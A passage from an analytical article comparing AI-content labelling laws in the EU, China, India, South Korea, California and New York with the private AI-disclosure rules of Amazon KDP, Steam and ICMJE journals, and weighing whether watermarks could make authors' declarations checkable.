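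### Laws and private rules side by side

The table compares these laws with the rules of Amazon, Steam and the medical journals that follow ICMJE.

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Recipient | Check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | AI providers | AI-generated or substantially altered content | Anyone with access to the detection tool | Authorities can test the marks | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
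| EU labelling duty | Professional users of AI | Deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | The audience | Authorities, including after complaints | The same maximum |
| China | AI services, platforms and people who post | AI-generated content of any kind | Platforms and the audience | Platforms look for hidden labels and other traces | Penalties under other laws |
| India | AI tools, large social platforms and their users | Realistic synthetic images, audio and video | The platform, then the audience | The platform verifies declarations | Loss of the platform's legal protection |
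| South Korea | Businesses offering AI products | Output of generative AI | Users of the product | Government investigation | Up to 30 million won |
| California | Large AI providers | AI-generated images, video and audio | Anyone who uses the detection tool | Hidden disclosures | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York | Makers of advertisements | A known synthetic performer | Viewers | No special check | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
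| Amazon KDP | Authors | AI-generated text, images or translations | Amazon | General content review | Rejection or removal of the book |
| Steam | Developers | AI content that players see or hear | Buyers | Review before release and player reports | Removal if content generated during play is illegal |
| ICMJE journals | Researchers | AI help with writing, analysis or figures | Editors and readers | Mostly the author's word | Correction or a misconduct finding |

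The EU's labelling duty is a self-disclosure requirement because it depends on people labelling their own work. A dishonest deployer can ignore it as easily as a dishonest author can tick "no" on Amazon's form. The main difference is that a public authority can investigate and fine the deployer, even if the content appears on their own website and no platform asked about AI.

Labelling laws go further than self-disclosure rules mainly when they bind someone other than the creator. An AI provider can mark an image whether or not the person who requested it wants a mark, and the mark can stay in the file when it moves between platforms. Amazon and Valve cannot use their own rules to make AI companies do this. China and India also require platforms to look for undeclared AI content, while Amazon and Valve can choose how thoroughly to check.

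Private rules cover much more ordinary creative work than the labelling laws do. Amazon asks about every AI-written novel and every AI-generated cover, even one that shows an imaginary creature. Valve asks about AI-generated imaginary scenery as well as simulated celebrities. Journals ask about AI used in data analysis, even if the text shows no sign of it. A publisher can use a contract to ask whether a plot came from a chatbot. It can also ask about copyright, which none of these labelling laws requires an author to explain.

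This division is partly deliberate. The Commission says Article 50 is meant to reduce deception, impersonation and manipulation, and a fantasy novel that isn't meant to deceive poses none of these risks. Readers who want to know whether a person wrote their novel have a different concern, and in Europe they still depend on private rules.

### Whether marks could make declarations checkable

Marks are most promising for images, because Amazon could look for signed metadata and a watermark whenever an author uploads a cover. Several AI companies are also moving towards the same watermark, which would reduce the number of tools a platform needs to check for marks. Google is working on its SynthID watermark with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

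Text is harder to check, for practical as well as technical reasons. The code allows providers to restrict their text detectors to verified experts, because these tools may give "misleading or low-confidence results". Its non-exhaustive list of those who should have access includes regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups, but not literary agents, prize juries or book publishers. A publisher might have to persuade each AI company separately that it has a legitimate need.

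A publisher with access to a provider's detection tool would get better evidence than a detector like Pangram can offer. On request, the tool must supply a digitally signed result with the time of the test and a code identifying the exact text tested, so an author could confirm that the publisher had tested the right version. Providers may also report how much of a text their system produced, and which parts. They must delete the submitted manuscript immediately, which addresses one of the Authors Guild's objections to pasting authors' work into chatbots.

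A larger problem is that the law requires marking under different conditions from those in private rules. The table compares what the Commission's guidelines require providers to mark with what Amazon requires authors to declare.

| Use of AI | Must the provider mark the output? | Must the author declare it to Amazon? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar in the author's chapter | No | No |
| Translating the author's novel | No | Yes |
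| Rewriting the author's chapter so that its style and structure change | Yes | No |
| Drafting a new chapter | Yes | Yes |
| Outlining a plot, after which the author writes the prose | Yes, but only the outline | No |

The marking rules and Amazon's disclosure rules give opposite answers for heavy rewriting and for translation. The Commission counts translation as a minor alteration. If Amazon relied on marks alone, it would miss some false declarations and wrongly suspect some honest authors. Providers can also mark more than the law requires, so a publisher would need to know each provider's practice.

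The marks are also too new to help with most manuscripts. By August, OpenAI had extended its marking to audio and planned to add text later. The duty to mark text from existing systems began only on 2 December, so text a chatbot wrote for a novelist before then may carry no mark, even if the novel comes out in 2028.

For now, platforms could use marks to prevent mistakes as well as to catch people lying. If an author ticks "no" to AI use but uploads a cover with an AI mark, the form could flag the mark and prompt the author to check with the designer before submitting.
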